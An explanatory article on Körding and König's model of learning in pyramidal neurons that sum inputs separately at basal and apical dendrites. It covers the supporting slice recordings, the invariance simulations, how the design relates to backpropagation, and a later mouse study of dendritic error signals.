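# Körding and König's model of learning in neurons with separate basal and apical dendrites (2000–2001)

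## What problem were Körding and König trying to solve?

In 2000 and 2001 Konrad Körding and Peter König, then at the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zürich, proposed that a pyramidal neuron, the most common excitatory neuron in the cerebral cortex, sums its inputs at two places. In their model, inputs to the basal dendrites, short branches near the cell body, mainly set the neuron's activity. Inputs to the apical dendrite, a single long branch that reaches towards the surface of the cortex, mainly determine whether the neuron learns and what it learns to respond to.

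Learning here means a change in the strength of synapses, the contacts through which one neuron excites or inhibits another. Nearly all network models of the time ignored the shape of the neuron. Spratling observed in *Cortical region interactions and the functional role of apical dendrites* (2002) that these models added up every input in the same way, wherever on the cell it arrived. Körding and König had a theoretical reason to want a second place where inputs are summed, and recordings from rat cortex published in 1999 suggested where it might be.

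### Hebbian learning and its limit

Theories of learning in the brain usually start from a conjecture by the psychologist Donald Hebb. In his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*, quoted in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Hebb supposed that when one cell "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" another, some growth or metabolic change makes the first cell better at exciting the second. The rules that grew out of this idea, known as Hebbian learning, strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. They use only what is available at the synapse, so it is easy to imagine them working in living tissue. Decades of experiments also support Hebbian learning, as Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) acknowledge in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, though they argue that it is not enough.

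Körding and König (2000), in *Two Sites of Synaptic Integration*, traced the difficulty to the fact that all of a neuron's synapses share one postsynaptic activity. Under a Hebbian rule, the change at a synapse depends on the activity of both the sending and the receiving neuron. One synapse can therefore influence how another changes only by making the receiving neuron fire more or less. But that firing is also the neuron's output, which it sends to later neurons.

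Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex fires when a vertical edge appears in one small patch of the visual field. It also receives fibres from neurons that respond to neighbouring patches, and these fibres carry useful evidence about which stimuli it should learn. If the neuron sums all its inputs at a single site, this second set of fibres can promote learning only by exciting the cell. If the fibres are weak, they hardly affect what the cell learns, but if they are strong, it fires even when its own patch contains no edge and sends a misleading signal downstream. Körding and König wrote that this arrangement "confounds" effects on plasticity with effects on activity, and that this makes it hard to build networks that optimise a global measure of performance.

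### Credit assignment and the second number

To improve a global measure of performance, such as the share of pictures a network labels correctly, a learning rule has to change each synapse according to how much it contributed to the result. Determining that contribution is the credit assignment problem. It is hard in a network with several layers because, as Guerguiev and colleagues explain, the effect of an early synapse depends on the connections that come after it. For example, in a network that sorts cats from dogs, an early neuron may feed mostly into the units for "dog". If that neuron is active when the picture shows a cat, a Hebbian rule strengthens its active inputs, although weakening them would improve performance. The activity of the two neurons at a synapse does not indicate whether strengthening it will help or harm performance. It is also not enough to broadcast a single signal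 of success or failure to the whole network, as some theories of reward learning suppose the brain's chemical modulators do, because different cells need different corrections.

Engineers solve the problem with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training deep networks. The algorithm needs two numbers for each neuron. The first is the neuron's activity, which is computed as signals pass forward from the input to the output. An objective function then scores the output. The second number is the derivative of this score with respect to the neuron's activity, or the rate at which the score would change if the neuron became slightly more active. The algorithm calculates these derivatives by working backwards from the last layer. A neuron's derivative, together with the activity of the sending neuron, determines the direction and size of the change to each incoming synapse.

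The two numbers have different jobs. The activity goes on to the next layer and takes part in the computation, whereas the derivative serves learning alone and must stay out of the forward signal. Körding and König (2001), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration*, pointed out that the requirement is not peculiar to backpropagation: many learning rules follow the gradient of some objective function, and in those networks every neuron has to store both variables. The first has an obvious physiological counterpart in the firing rate. The second had no clear one, which is part of why neuroscientists often called such algorithms biologically unrealistic. (Critics also objected that backpropagation needs feedback connections whose strengths match the forward ones.)

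Guerguiev and colleagues, writing sixteen years later, gave two reasons to doubt that a second neuron holds the derivative for the first. Each neuron would need its own partner cell or circuit, and nobody has found such a pairing in the neocortex. The derivative can also be positive or negative, so the partner would have to signal the sign by firing above or below a baseline rate. As the error shrinks during training, random variation in the firing would flip the sign more often, and synapses would strengthen when they should weaken. These objections make such circuits less plausible without ruling them out, and they make a second variable inside the same cell look attractive.

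### What the recordings showed

Neurons signal with action potentials, or spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage that start near the cell body and travel down the axon to other cells. In 1994 Greg Stuart and Bert Sakmann recorded directly from apical dendrites and found that a single spike also travels back into the dendritic tree, shrinking as it goes. The review *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* describes this returning spike as a signal of the neuron's output level to its own dendrites. In 1997 Sakmann and other colleagues reported that the far part of the apical dendrite can itself start a calcium spike, a strong and prolonged rise in the voltage inside the cell (depolarisation).

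In *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999) studied how these two events interact. They used slices of somatosensory cortex from rats four to eight weeks old, and placed three electrodes on a single pyramidal neuron in layer 5, one of the deep layers of the cortex. One electrode was at the soma, or cell body, and two were along the apical dendrite. The dendritic electrodes were 0.40 and 0.77 mm from the soma according to the figure in the original article, but 0.45 and 0.78 mm according to the version of the recordings that Körding and König printed from data Larkum supplied. The experimenters could use the electrodes to measure voltage and to inject current, which in the dendrite they shaped to resemble the effect of natural synaptic input.

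When they injected enough current at the soma to cause one spike, the spike spread back into the apical dendrite, where it arrived smaller and broader and did not set off a calcium spike. A small current at the far dendritic electrode, 0.3 nanoamperes in the cell they illustrate, raised the voltage at the soma by only 1.4 millivolts. A current four times as large at the same electrode triggered a calcium spike, whose long depolarisation reached the soma within a few milliseconds and produced a burst, a rapid series of ordinary spikes.

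Larkum and colleagues then combined the two weak stimuli. The same 0.3 nanoamperes in the dendrite, starting 5 milliseconds after the current at the soma, now triggered a calcium spike and a burst. They saw this in all 27 cells they tested. On average, the returning spike halved the dendritic current needed for a calcium spike, and the resulting bursts contained two or three spikes at about 100 per second. In eight cells where they varied the interval, the threshold was lowest at 5 milliseconds, and when the dendritic current came 10 to 130 milliseconds after the somatic spike, the threshold was slightly higher than with no spike.

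The apical dendrite appealed to Körding and König because it adds up its own inputs and has its own threshold, below which its state barely affects the neuron's output. These properties are roughly what the second variable of a learning rule requires. The separation is only partial, though. Strong apical input can trigger a calcium spike, which causes a burst and so changes what the neuron sends to other cells. Somatic activity, in turn, makes calcium spikes easier to start. *Neurons with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration Learn Invariant Representations* (Körding and König, 2001) models the effect of somatic activity on calcium spikes but leaves out the effect of calcium spikes on output, and lists this omission among its simplifications. A calcium spike is also closer to an all-or-none event than to a graded quantity with a sign, so it is better suited to switching learning on or off than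 to representing a derivative.

The mechanism seemed less reliable when synaptic input replaced the injected current. Larkum and colleagues stimulated fibres in layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, and paired this with a somatic spike. Three of ten cells produced a calcium spike. In the other seven, the calcium spike was small or absent until the experimenters added low doses of drugs that block inhibition. The length of the dendrite may also matter. In the simulations of *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons*, a detailed model cell burst in response to paired stimulation, but the effect vanished when its apical trunk was about half as long.

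### From bursts to learning

Larkum and colleagues also recorded from inhibitory neurons connected to the pyramidal cells. In all five pairs they tested, a single spike in the inhibitory neuron abolished the calcium spike and its burst but left the first spike at the soma intact. In the pair they illustrate, the inhibitory input shifted the dendritic voltage by less than one millivolt. When they stimulated inhibitory fibres electrically, they could block the calcium spike even if the stimulation came up to 400 milliseconds before it was due. From this sensitivity to inhibition, Körding and König inferred that neighbouring neurons compete, and that only a few of them generate a calcium spike in response to any one stimulus.

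Larkum and colleagues proposed that their mechanism lets a neuron associate inputs that arrive in different layers at nearly the same time, but they did not measure changes in synaptic strength. Körding and König took the link to learning chiefly from Pike and colleagues' *Postsynaptic bursting is essential for 'Hebbian' induction of associative long-term potentiation* (1999). Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse, and Pike and colleagues tested what pattern of activity produces it in slices of adult rat hippocampus.

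Pike and colleagues activated a synapse ten times in step with ten single spikes in the receiving neuron, at five per second, and repeated the series twelve times. This procedure closely follows Hebb's rule, but twenty minutes later the synaptic response was at 95% of its starting size. When the same number of spikes was grouped into bursts, the response rose to 163%. They then tested bursts on each side of the synapse separately and found that, under these conditions, strengthening depended on bursts in the receiving neuron. Bursts in the sending neurons paired with single spikes in the receiving one produced no change specific to the stimulated synapses. Single spikes in the sending neurons, arriving 10 milliseconds before bursts in the receiving one, raised the response to 150%, compared with 84% at control synapses.

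Körding and König combined the two findings. Strong apical input causes a calcium spike, a calcium spike causes a burst, and a burst permits Hebbian change, so strong apical input should switch on Hebbian learning at the neuron's active synapses. Each link had some experimental support, but the whole chain was inferred from different cells, because the burst result came from the hippocampus and the calcium spikes from layer 5 of the neocortex. For the neocortex, they could cite work by Artola, Bröcher and Singer (1990) on slices of rat visual cortex. That work was evidence that potentiation needs strong postsynaptic activity, which is a weaker claim than that it needs bursts. Later evidence for the burst requirement also came from the hippocampus. In *Burst firing is required for induction of Hebbian LTP*, a second, stronger round of stimulation increased synaptic responses by 44% in cells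 prone to bursting and had no appreciable effect in cells that fire regularly.

### Where the two sets of inputs come from

A second site of summation is useful mainly if it receives different signals from the first, and the anatomy suggests that it does. Cortical areas form a rough hierarchy, with areas close to the senses at the bottom, and most connections between areas run in both directions. According to Spratling, fibres that ascend the hierarchy end mostly in layer 4, on small cells that pass the signal to the basal dendrites of pyramidal neurons. Descending fibres end mainly in layers 1 and 6. In layer 1 they connect mainly to the apical dendritic tufts of pyramidal neurons in layers 2, 3 and 5.

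Bottom-up input therefore tends to arrive at the basal dendrites, where it can drive the cell, and top-down input at the apical dendrites, where, on this theory, it can control learning. Körding and König added that long-range connections from other cortical areas also reach the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells, so the signal that controls learning need not come from a higher area. They said that the anatomy is complicated and that assigning bottom-up input to the basal dendrites is an approximation, but the theory depends on it. If sensory and top-down fibres mixed freely on both dendrites, the neuron would still have two sites, but the apical one would no longer carry a separate signal about what to learn.

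### The four papers

Körding and König developed the idea in four overlapping papers. *Learning with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration* (*Network*, 2000) proposed that a neuron should learn to transmit the part of its input that is relevant to other areas. In a paper for the IJCNN conference in Como (2000), they modeled calcium spikes as the trigger for Hebbian learning and reported that neurons came to respond to features correlated with activity in a higher layer. In the *Journal of Computational Neuroscience* (2001), they identified the two sites with the two variables of abstract learning rules, and used them to implement backpropagation and a form of self-supervised learning. In the longest paper, published in *Neural Computation* (2001), they trained networks without labels to produce invariant responses, which stay the same when an irrelevant property of the stimulus, such as its position,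 changes. A related paper, *A spike based learning rule for generation of invariant representations* (2000), extended such results from neurons with continuous outputs to neurons that fire individual spikes.

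## How does the two-site neuron learn without labels?

In unsupervised learning, a network receives pictures or other input without labels, so something else must determine which features its neurons learn to represent. In Körding and König's networks, signals from other neurons determine this. A neuron learns to respond to the parts of its basal input that tend to occur together with activity at its apical dendrite.

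Körding and König reported the basic results in 2000. Neurons with non-overlapping receptive fields, each responding to its own patch of the input, learned to fire together and passed on mainly the information that was correlated across the patches. Körding and König compared learning guided by a higher layer to maximising the mutual information between the input and higher areas, which is how much the state of one reveals about the other.

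The condition for learning changed from paper to paper. According to Spratling, a neuron in the *Network* paper learned when its total basal and apical activation passed a threshold, and in the conference paper when its apical input alone passed one. In the 2001 *Neural Computation* paper, only the neuron with the strongest apical signal learned. Spratling's own 1999 model scaled the size of each synaptic change by the strength of the apical input, rather than switching learning on or off, and weak apical input could reverse the direction of the change.

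### Why agreement can replace a label

The 2001 paper applies the idea to invariant responses. Complex cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge of one orientation even when its position changes slightly. Neurons higher in the visual system respond to a face or a toy across changes in position, size and rotation. This tolerance reduces the number of neurons needed to cover all stimuli. If every cell responded only to one exact combination of properties, that number would grow exponentially with the number of properties.

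Engineers often built invariance into a network by copying one detector to every position in the image, which required the designer to know in advance which changes the network should ignore. Körding and König relied instead on regularities of the world. An object that is present now will probably be present a moment later, and an object that covers one part of the retina probably covers the neighbouring part too. A property that two neighbouring patches share therefore probably belongs to the object, while one that varies independently between them is probably incidental. In natural scenes, edge orientation is much more strongly correlated between neighbouring patches than edge position is, so a network that keeps what the patches share should keep orientation and discard position.

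### The model step by step

For each stimulus, the program computes the activities from the lowest layer to the highest and then the apical potentials from the highest layer to the lowest. It then selects the neurons that learn and changes their weights, which represent synaptic strengths.

A neuron's activity A represents its average firing rate and depends on basal input:

A = [x − m]₊ / (N a²)

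Here x combines the basal inputs, each multiplied by the weight of its synapse. It is the sum of these products in the second layer and the largest of them in the third, so a third-layer neuron can respond to any one of several inputs. The mean activity of the layer, m, acts as inhibition, and the bracket sets negative values to zero. N is the number of basal inputs, and a is the neuron's running average activity, with a time constant of 1,000 stimuli. Dividing by N and a keeps a few neurons from dominating the layer.

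The apical potential D is simpler:

D = c + αA

The context, c, is the weighted sum of the inputs to the apical dendrite. The second term represents spikes that travel back from the cell body, and α sets how much they contribute.

In each layer of each stream (a separate chain of layers with its own input), only the neuron with the highest D has a calcium spike, and only that neuron learns. Each of its weights w changes by

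Δw = η(p + s − w)

where p is the activity of the sending neuron and η is the learning rate, normally 0.002. The term s is 1 if the sending neuron has just had a calcium spike itself and 0 otherwise. The weights therefore move towards the pattern of activity that the neuron is receiving: synapses from active neurons strengthen and synapses from silent ones weaken. Apical synapses follow the same rule. A small additional term makes neurons that have not learned for a long time more likely to do so, which prevents any from dropping out for good.

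Suppose two neurons compete. The first has a context of 0.8 and an activity of 0.2, so the other stream supports it but the stimulus barely drives it. The second has a context of 0.3 and an activity of 0.9. At α = 0.1, their apical potentials are 0.82 and 0.39, and the first neuron learns. At α = 1, they are 1.0 and 1.2, and the second learns. Above an α of about 0.71, the neuron that responds best to the stimulus wins despite its weaker context, much as it would under ordinary competitive Hebbian learning.

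The program finds the winner by comparing numbers, which no cortical cell can do. Calcium spikes are sensitive to inhibition, which makes competition plausible but does not show that a real circuit would settle on exactly one winner for every stimulus.

### The two-stream experiment

In the main simulation, two streams receive input from neighbouring patches of a scene. Each has an input layer of 10 by 10 neurons, a second layer of 50 and a third layer of 4. The stimuli are blurred bars. On every presentation, the bars in the two patches have the same orientation but independent positions. The third layer of each stream projects to the apical dendrites of the other stream's third layer, and no other neurons receive apical input from elsewhere. All weights start at random values, and training lasts 40,000 presentations.

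Neurons in the second layer learned to respond to a bar of one orientation at one position. With no context, their apical potential depends only on their own activity, so the most active neuron learns, and different neurons come to respond to different stimuli.

Third-layer neurons came to respond to one orientation at any position. Suppose a neuron in the left stream receives apical input from a neuron in the right stream that has begun to favour vertical bars. When a vertical bar appears in both patches, the right-hand neuron raises the left-hand neuron's apical potential, and the left-hand neuron strengthens its synapse from whichever second-layer cell is active. The next vertical bar on the left appears at a different position and activates a different second-layer cell, but the apical signal again selects the same third-layer neuron. Over many trials, that neuron strengthens its synapses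 from vertical detectors at every position. Its signal to the right-hand neuron also becomes more reliable, so a weak initial preference in either stream can grow in both.

The network learned slowly. Körding and König measured agreement between the two third layers with a correlation coefficient that equals 1 when both layers have extracted the same variable. They repeated the run at three learning rates.

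| Learning rate | Presentations to reach a correlation of 0.75 | Later correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | about 13,500 | 0.96 |
| 0.002 | about 7,000 | 0.94 |
| 0.008 | about 4,000 | 0.88 |

Faster learning reduced accuracy somewhat. Körding and König conceded that it should in theory be possible to learn invariances more quickly. Learning is slow partly because, at a learning rate of 0.002, each learning event closes only one five-hundredth of the gap between a weight and its target, and only one neuron per layer and stream learns from each stimulus.

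### How separate the two signals must be

Real apical dendrites respond to the cell's own spikes as well as to context, so the rule's plausibility depends on how much mixing of the two it still works with. Körding and König varied the mixing parameter α and found that invariance broke down at about 1, where the neuron's own activity affects learning roughly as much as the context does. This is hard to reconcile with their list of default parameters, which gives α = 1. The control is the better guide, and it indicates that context must outweigh the neuron's own activity for the mechanism to work.

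They pointed out that physiologists could test this by separately measuring the effects of lateral input and somatic activity on calcium spikes. The slice recordings by Larkum and colleagues give a rough first indication, which does not fit the model especially well. In those cells a returning spike halved the dendritic current needed for a calcium spike, so at threshold the cell's own spike contributed about as much as the dendritic input, a ratio near 1. But that figure comes from one spike at a favourable interval, with injected current in place of synaptic input, so it can hardly establish the value of α in a working brain.

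The rule was less sensitive to imperfect stimuli. With context dominant, the network still learned invariant responses when the orientations in the two patches could differ by up to 67.5 degrees either way. At α = 1, a limited correlation in position even helped, because it moved the network out of temporary states where learning had stalled. When position and orientation were both perfectly correlated, the neurons became selective for both, as the principle predicts, because the stimuli then gave no basis for treating position as incidental.

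### What happens with a single site

To test whether the second site was necessary, Körding and König replaced the third-layer cells with neurons that sum all their inputs at a single site. Input from the other stream now contributed directly to a cell's activity, scaled by a factor μ. Because each stream's activity depended on the other's, the program updated both twenty times per stimulus to let them settle. The most active neuron updated its weights by the same rule as before.

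With a small μ, the one-site neurons did not become properly invariant. At μ = 0.6 they were more invariant, but still far less so than two-site neurons, even though 60% of their activity came from the other stream. With that much outside input, they were no longer detectors of what was in their own patch. At a μ of about 1, their activity grew without limit. A one-site neuron of this kind can detect local features or learn invariance, but it cannot do both well. This is the paper's main evidence that a second site improves learning.

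The control covers only one way to build a one-site network. Körding and König argued that the same trade-off should affect a 1994 model by O'Reilly and Johnson, in which delayed excitation from other neurons supplies the learning signal, but they did not simulate it. Other one-site models avoid mixing the two signals by sending them at different times. Spratling regarded such schemes as complicated, which is a reason to prefer two sites but does not rule out using one.

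The two-site network also avoids the trade-off partly because the model leaves out the bursts that calcium spikes cause. *Nonlinear Dendritic Coincidence Detection for Supervised Learning* (2021) describes how basal and apical input together trigger bursts that exceed the highest firing rate basal input can produce alone. Körding and König acknowledged that if the model included these bursts, context would influence signal processing as well as learning. Some of the confusion between the two roles would then return. It might be modest, since only the winning neuron in each layer would burst, but the 2001 simulations cannot show how large it would be.

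### Learning from time and from higher areas

The neurons can also learn from a single stream, with their own recent activity taking the place of signals from the neighbouring patch. Körding and König showed this in another simulation, in which each third-layer neuron's apical potential kept a fading trace of the neuron's recent activity, with a time constant of ten presentations. The bar's orientation drifted by at most 9 degrees from one presentation to the next. A neuron that had just responded to a near-vertical bar still had a raised apical potential when a similar bar appeared elsewhere, so it learned to respond to that bar too. The neurons again became selective for the bar's orientation but not its position.

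The physiological evidence for this version is weaker. The trace has to outlast several different stimuli, but in the recordings by Larkum and colleagues a somatic spike made calcium spikes easier to trigger for only a few milliseconds. A slower process in the cell or the circuit would have to maintain the trace.

Which property a neuron learns to ignore depends on its apical input as well as on the stimuli. To simulate feedback from a higher area, Körding and König added ten units above a single stream and fixed each in advance to respond to bars of any orientation at certain positions. The third-layer neurons then became selective for position and invariant to orientation, the opposite of the earlier result. Körding and König treated this as a case of their principle from 2000 that neurons should transmit what is relevant elsewhere. The network received no explicit labels, but the ten units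 worked much like a supervisor because the programmers had chosen their tuning. The simulation does not show how a higher area would acquire useful tuning.

The two kinds of guidance interfered when Körding and König combined them. They gave the left stream of the two-stream network an extra input from a unit that responded to a quarter of all positions. One left-hand neuron learned to signal that range of positions, and the others learned orientations. But only one neuron can learn from each stimulus, and the position-selective neuron was the one that learned from every bar in its range. The other neurons stopped responding there, so they became only partly invariant to position. Körding and König had deliberately set up conflicting demands, and they left the extraction of several variables at once as a major problem for future research. The interference comes more from the single-winner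 rule than from the two sites, so a softer form of competition might reduce it.

### Adding more streams

A patch of visual cortex has many neighbours, so Körding and König also ran networks with two, four and six streams. To save computing time, they dropped the bars and set the input directly. Each stream had four output neurons and twelve input neurons. The inputs represented four classes, which correspond to orientations, in three versions each, which correspond to positions. All streams received the same classes, but the versions varied independently.

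Several classes were often active at once, as when a scene contains several edges. This makes the task harder because a neuron in one stream may learn to associate its class with a different class in another stream. The parameter p_c controlled how often several classes were active together. At p_c = 0.4, two active classes were 0.4 times as likely as one.

Each output neuron typically learned one class. Occasionally two neurons in a stream responded to the same two classes. The network usually corrected this, but it could take a long time. More streams made learning faster, and false associations slowed small networks more than large ones. But in the easiest condition, four and six streams gave nearly the same results, so the benefit of adding streams may level off.

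Körding and König estimated from the length of lateral connections in the cat that about 38 streams interact in the visual cortex, and they argued that this would make learning much faster and more stable. That is far more than the six streams they tested. All the inputs were artificial, with single bars in the large network and binary patterns in the small one.

### What earlier models had already shown

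Learning from agreement between streams predates Körding and König's model. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (1992), Becker and Hinton trained modules that received adjacent patches of an image to produce matching outputs. The network discovered the depth of curved surfaces in pairs of dot patterns without prior knowledge of depth. Der and Smyth explain in *Local Online Learning of Coherent Information* that the method maximises the mutual information between the modules' outputs, and that its weight changes require global information that a single synapse would not have.

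Phillips, Kay and Smyth (1995), in *The discovery of structure by multi-stream networks of local processors*, came closer to the two-site neuron. Each unit had receptive-field input and a separate contextual input. The context guided both learning and processing towards information that was predictable across streams, without getting mixed into what the unit transmitted about its receptive field. The networks could find this information even when it was not the most prominent feature within any one stream, and they performed better with more streams. This work was a clear precedent for two central parts of the 2001 paper, the use of separate context and the advantage of many streams.

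Der and Smyth then looked for simpler rules, because the earlier local method had to store distributions whose size grew exponentially with the number of inputs. In their networks, a unit has an output p, driven by its receptive field, and a prediction q of that output, computed from context. The rule that worked best maximises their covariance, ⟨(p − p̄)(q − q̄)⟩, where the bars mark averages. The covariance is large when output and prediction rise and fall together, and a Hebbian rule can approximate the required learning. The pair p and q closely resembles Körding and König's A and D.

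Others had also assigned different signals to the two sets of dendrites. Körding and König cite a 1997 model by Eisele in which one type of dendrite represents the states a system can come from and the other represents the states it can go to. Eisele mapped these two types onto apical and basal dendrites. In a model Möller and Groß proposed in the mid-1990s, sensory input arrives at the apical dendrites and internal predictions arrive at the basal ones, which Spratling notes is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

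Körding and König added a specific physiological mechanism, the calcium spike, that lets context control learning, and they showed that one rule can use space, time and feedback. They did not claim to outperform the earlier algorithms. Those algorithms had explicit goal functions, but Körding and König derived their rule from physiology, so it was, in their words, "not possible to write down its goal function explicitly". Without such a function, there is no general account of what the network optimises or when it will succeed, and the evidence consists of the simulations.

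Körding and König soon worked with Kayser, Einhäuser and others on a version with a stated objective and more realistic input. In *Extracting Slow Subspaces from Natural Videos Leads to Complex Cells*, they trained a network on videos from a camera mounted on a cat's head, using gradient ascent on an objective based on how quickly the network's outputs changed. The resulting units, like complex cells, were invariant to position and to reversals of contrast. The network used abstract feature detectors instead of two-site neurons, so the result supports learning from temporal continuity in natural scenes but does not test the calcium-spike mechanism.

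## Can the same neuron carry out backpropagation?

In the invariance simulations, the apical potential only had to determine which neuron learned from a stimulus. For backpropagation, it must also determine how much each neuron's synapses change and in which direction. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration*, Körding and König used the two-site neuron for backpropagation and for a self-supervised algorithm, which takes its targets from the data instead of from labels. They described the change from a one-site neuron as "a modest increase of complexity".

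### The calculation

Consider a network with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. Let a be a neuron's activity, t its target, and w_kj the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron k. If the score is minus half the squared difference between output and target, and the output neurons simply pass on their summed input, the error of output neuron k is

δ_k = t_k − a_k

A positive error means that the neuron should be more active. The error of hidden neuron j is

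δ_j = φ′(x_j) Σ_k w_kj δ_k

The sum adds up the output errors, each multiplied by the weight through which neuron j affects that output, and gives the derivative that the second site would store. The factor φ′(x_j) is the slope of the activation function, or how much the neuron's activity rises when its summed input x_j rises slightly. Each incoming weight then changes by

Δw_ji = η δ_j a_i

where η is the learning rate and a_i is the activity of the sending neuron.

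A chain of three neurons illustrates the steps, with numbers chosen for convenience and a slope of 1 throughout. The input is 1 and the two weights are 0.5 and 2, so the hidden neuron's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 1.5, the output error is 0.5 and the hidden error is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight grows by 0.1 × 1.0 × 1 = 0.1 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The output rises to 1.215, closer to the target. If the target is 0.5 instead, both errors change sign and the output falls.

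| | Target 1.5 | Target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output error | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hidden error | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| New first weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| New second weight | 2.025 | 1.975 |
| New output | 1.215 | 0.79 |
| New output under a plain Hebbian rule | 1.13 | 1.13 |

A plain Hebbian rule, which multiplies the activities on the two sides of each synapse, increases both weights by 0.05 whether the target is 1.5 or 0.5. The increase helps with the first target but does harm with the second.

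The hidden neuron in this chain has to hold two numbers, an activity of 0.5 and an error of 1.0. If it added them at a single site, it would transmit 1.5 and the output would rise from 1 to 3.

Computers keep activities and errors apart by calculating the activities first and the errors afterwards. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, a review of dendritic learning models, point out that this is difficult for a brain because the error becomes available only after activity has crossed the whole network, and by then the neurons may be responding to something else. Separate dendritic sites let a cell hold an activity and an error at the same time, but the error must still arrive before the activity it refers to has gone.

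### One design for supervised and unsupervised learning

In this model, the same neuron design can support supervised and unsupervised learning, and only the source of the apical input differs. Learning is supervised when that input carries an error calculated from a label, and unsupervised when it comes from a neighbouring stream, as in the invariance simulations.

The invariance network and backpropagation share this design but use different learning rules. In the invariance network, a low apical potential only leaves the neuron's weights unchanged. In backpropagation, the apical variable multiplies every weight change, so a negative value must weaken synapses that a positive value would strengthen. New connections alone would therefore not enable a cell that can do one of these to do the other.

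### What the second site does not supply

Besides a place to store the error, backpropagation needs a way to deliver the right value there. The sum for δ_j uses the weights of the forward connections from the hidden neuron to the outputs, but the errors have to travel the other way. Synapses transmit in one direction, so separate feedback fibres must carry the errors, and for exact backpropagation their strengths must match the forward ones. This requirement is called weight transport. In the chain, the feedback connection would need a strength of 2 at first and 2.025 after one step of learning, but the new forward weight isn't available at that synapse.

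Feedback weights that only approximately match the forward weights may be good enough, but they can also give a hidden neuron an error with the wrong sign. Suppose the neuron influences two outputs through weights of 2 and −1, and each output has an error of 0.5. The correct hidden error is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the feedback weights are 1 and −2, they have the right signs but the wrong sizes. The calculated error is then 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the neuron would reduce its activity when it should increase it.

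The sign of the error is a separate difficulty, because a calcium spike cannot be negative. A cell could in principle signal negative errors by lowering its rate of calcium spikes below some baseline, but the objection about noise that Guerguiev and colleagues raised against partner neurons applies here too. A graded apical voltage might represent both signs more naturally, but the synapses would need a way to detect it.

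A neuron must also send its error to the layer below. The output neuron in the chain has an activity of 1 and an error of 0.5, and the hidden neuron needs to receive the error. In a deeper network, the hidden neuron would have to pass its own error down as well. But a neuron has only one axon, whose spikes already represent its activity. The design stores the error in the apical dendrite to keep it out of this forward signal, so the error has no obvious way to reach other neurons.

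Finally, something has to provide the target. The illustration assumes a target of 1.5, and in machine learning a person usually supplies a label, but an animal rarely receives the correct activity for each of its output neurons. The self-supervised approach partly solves this problem by using a signal from a neighbouring stream or a later moment instead of a label. This works only to the extent that the chosen signal agrees with what the animal needs to learn.

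### Looking for error signals in mice

For a long time, researchers had no good way to test whether apical dendrites carry errors, because an error exists only relative to some objective. They do not know which objective a piece of cortex is optimising or how any one neuron contributes to it. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by defining the objective themselves. They cite Körding and König's 2001 paper among the theories that place feedback in a separate dendritic compartment. According to MIT, where the group works, the study later appeared in *Nature* on 25 February 2026.

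The researchers watched layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of six mice through a microscope, using a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell. In each mouse they picked eight or ten neurons with clear signals and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in the first group, P+, rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the second, P−, rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the threshold so that activity from the baseline recording would succeed half the time.

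According to the January 2025 preprint, the mice succeeded on 63% of trials in the first eight days and 80% in the next six. The P+ neurons stayed about as active as they had been at the start, while the P− neurons became less active. The two groups were intermingled and equally active at first, so a general change in excitability could not explain the improvement.

To separate the dendritic signal from the cell's own output, the team recorded each neuron at two points on its apical trunk. The lower point stood in for the cell body, and the upper one lay just below the tuft, where the dendrite branches near the cortical surface. Calcium events nearly always occurred at both points together, but their relative sizes varied. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted the size of the dendritic event from the size of the somatic one. The residual is the actual size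 of the dendritic event minus the predicted size. If a somatic event of a given size usually comes with a dendritic event of 8 units and this time the dendritic event reaches 9, the residual is +1. Anaesthesia, which weakens top-down input, lowered the residuals, as expected if they reflect input to the apical dendrite.

The residuals contained some information that the somatic signal lacked, though the effects were modest but statistically clear. In about a fifth of 466 neurons, the preceding activity of surrounding cells predicted whether a dendritic event would be larger or smaller than expected with 61% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%. Across the population, residuals distinguished successes from failures 57% of the time in the two seconds before a trial ended and 63% of the time in the two seconds after.

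The comparison between P+ and P− neurons bears most directly on credit assignment, because a global signal should affect the dendrites of both groups in the same way, whereas a signal suited to each neuron's role should affect them in opposite ways. When the pattern was moving towards the target, the average standardised residual was 0.005 in P+ neurons and −0.14 in P− neurons. When it was moving away, the values were −0.10 and 0.05. This reversal, which a single broadcast signal cannot easily produce, appeared in all six mice and persisted when Francioni and colleagues restricted the analysis to neurons whose somatic activity was the same in both periods.

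### How close is this to backpropagation?

The reversal is good evidence for neuron-specific signals in apical dendrites, but weaker evidence for the signal backpropagation needs. As Francioni and colleagues acknowledge, the residuals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. This is a derivative over time, whereas backpropagation uses the derivative of the score with respect to a neuron's activity. Until the pattern reached the target, a backpropagated error would push P+ neurons to become more active and P− neurons less active. The measured signals instead reversed whenever the pattern changed direction.

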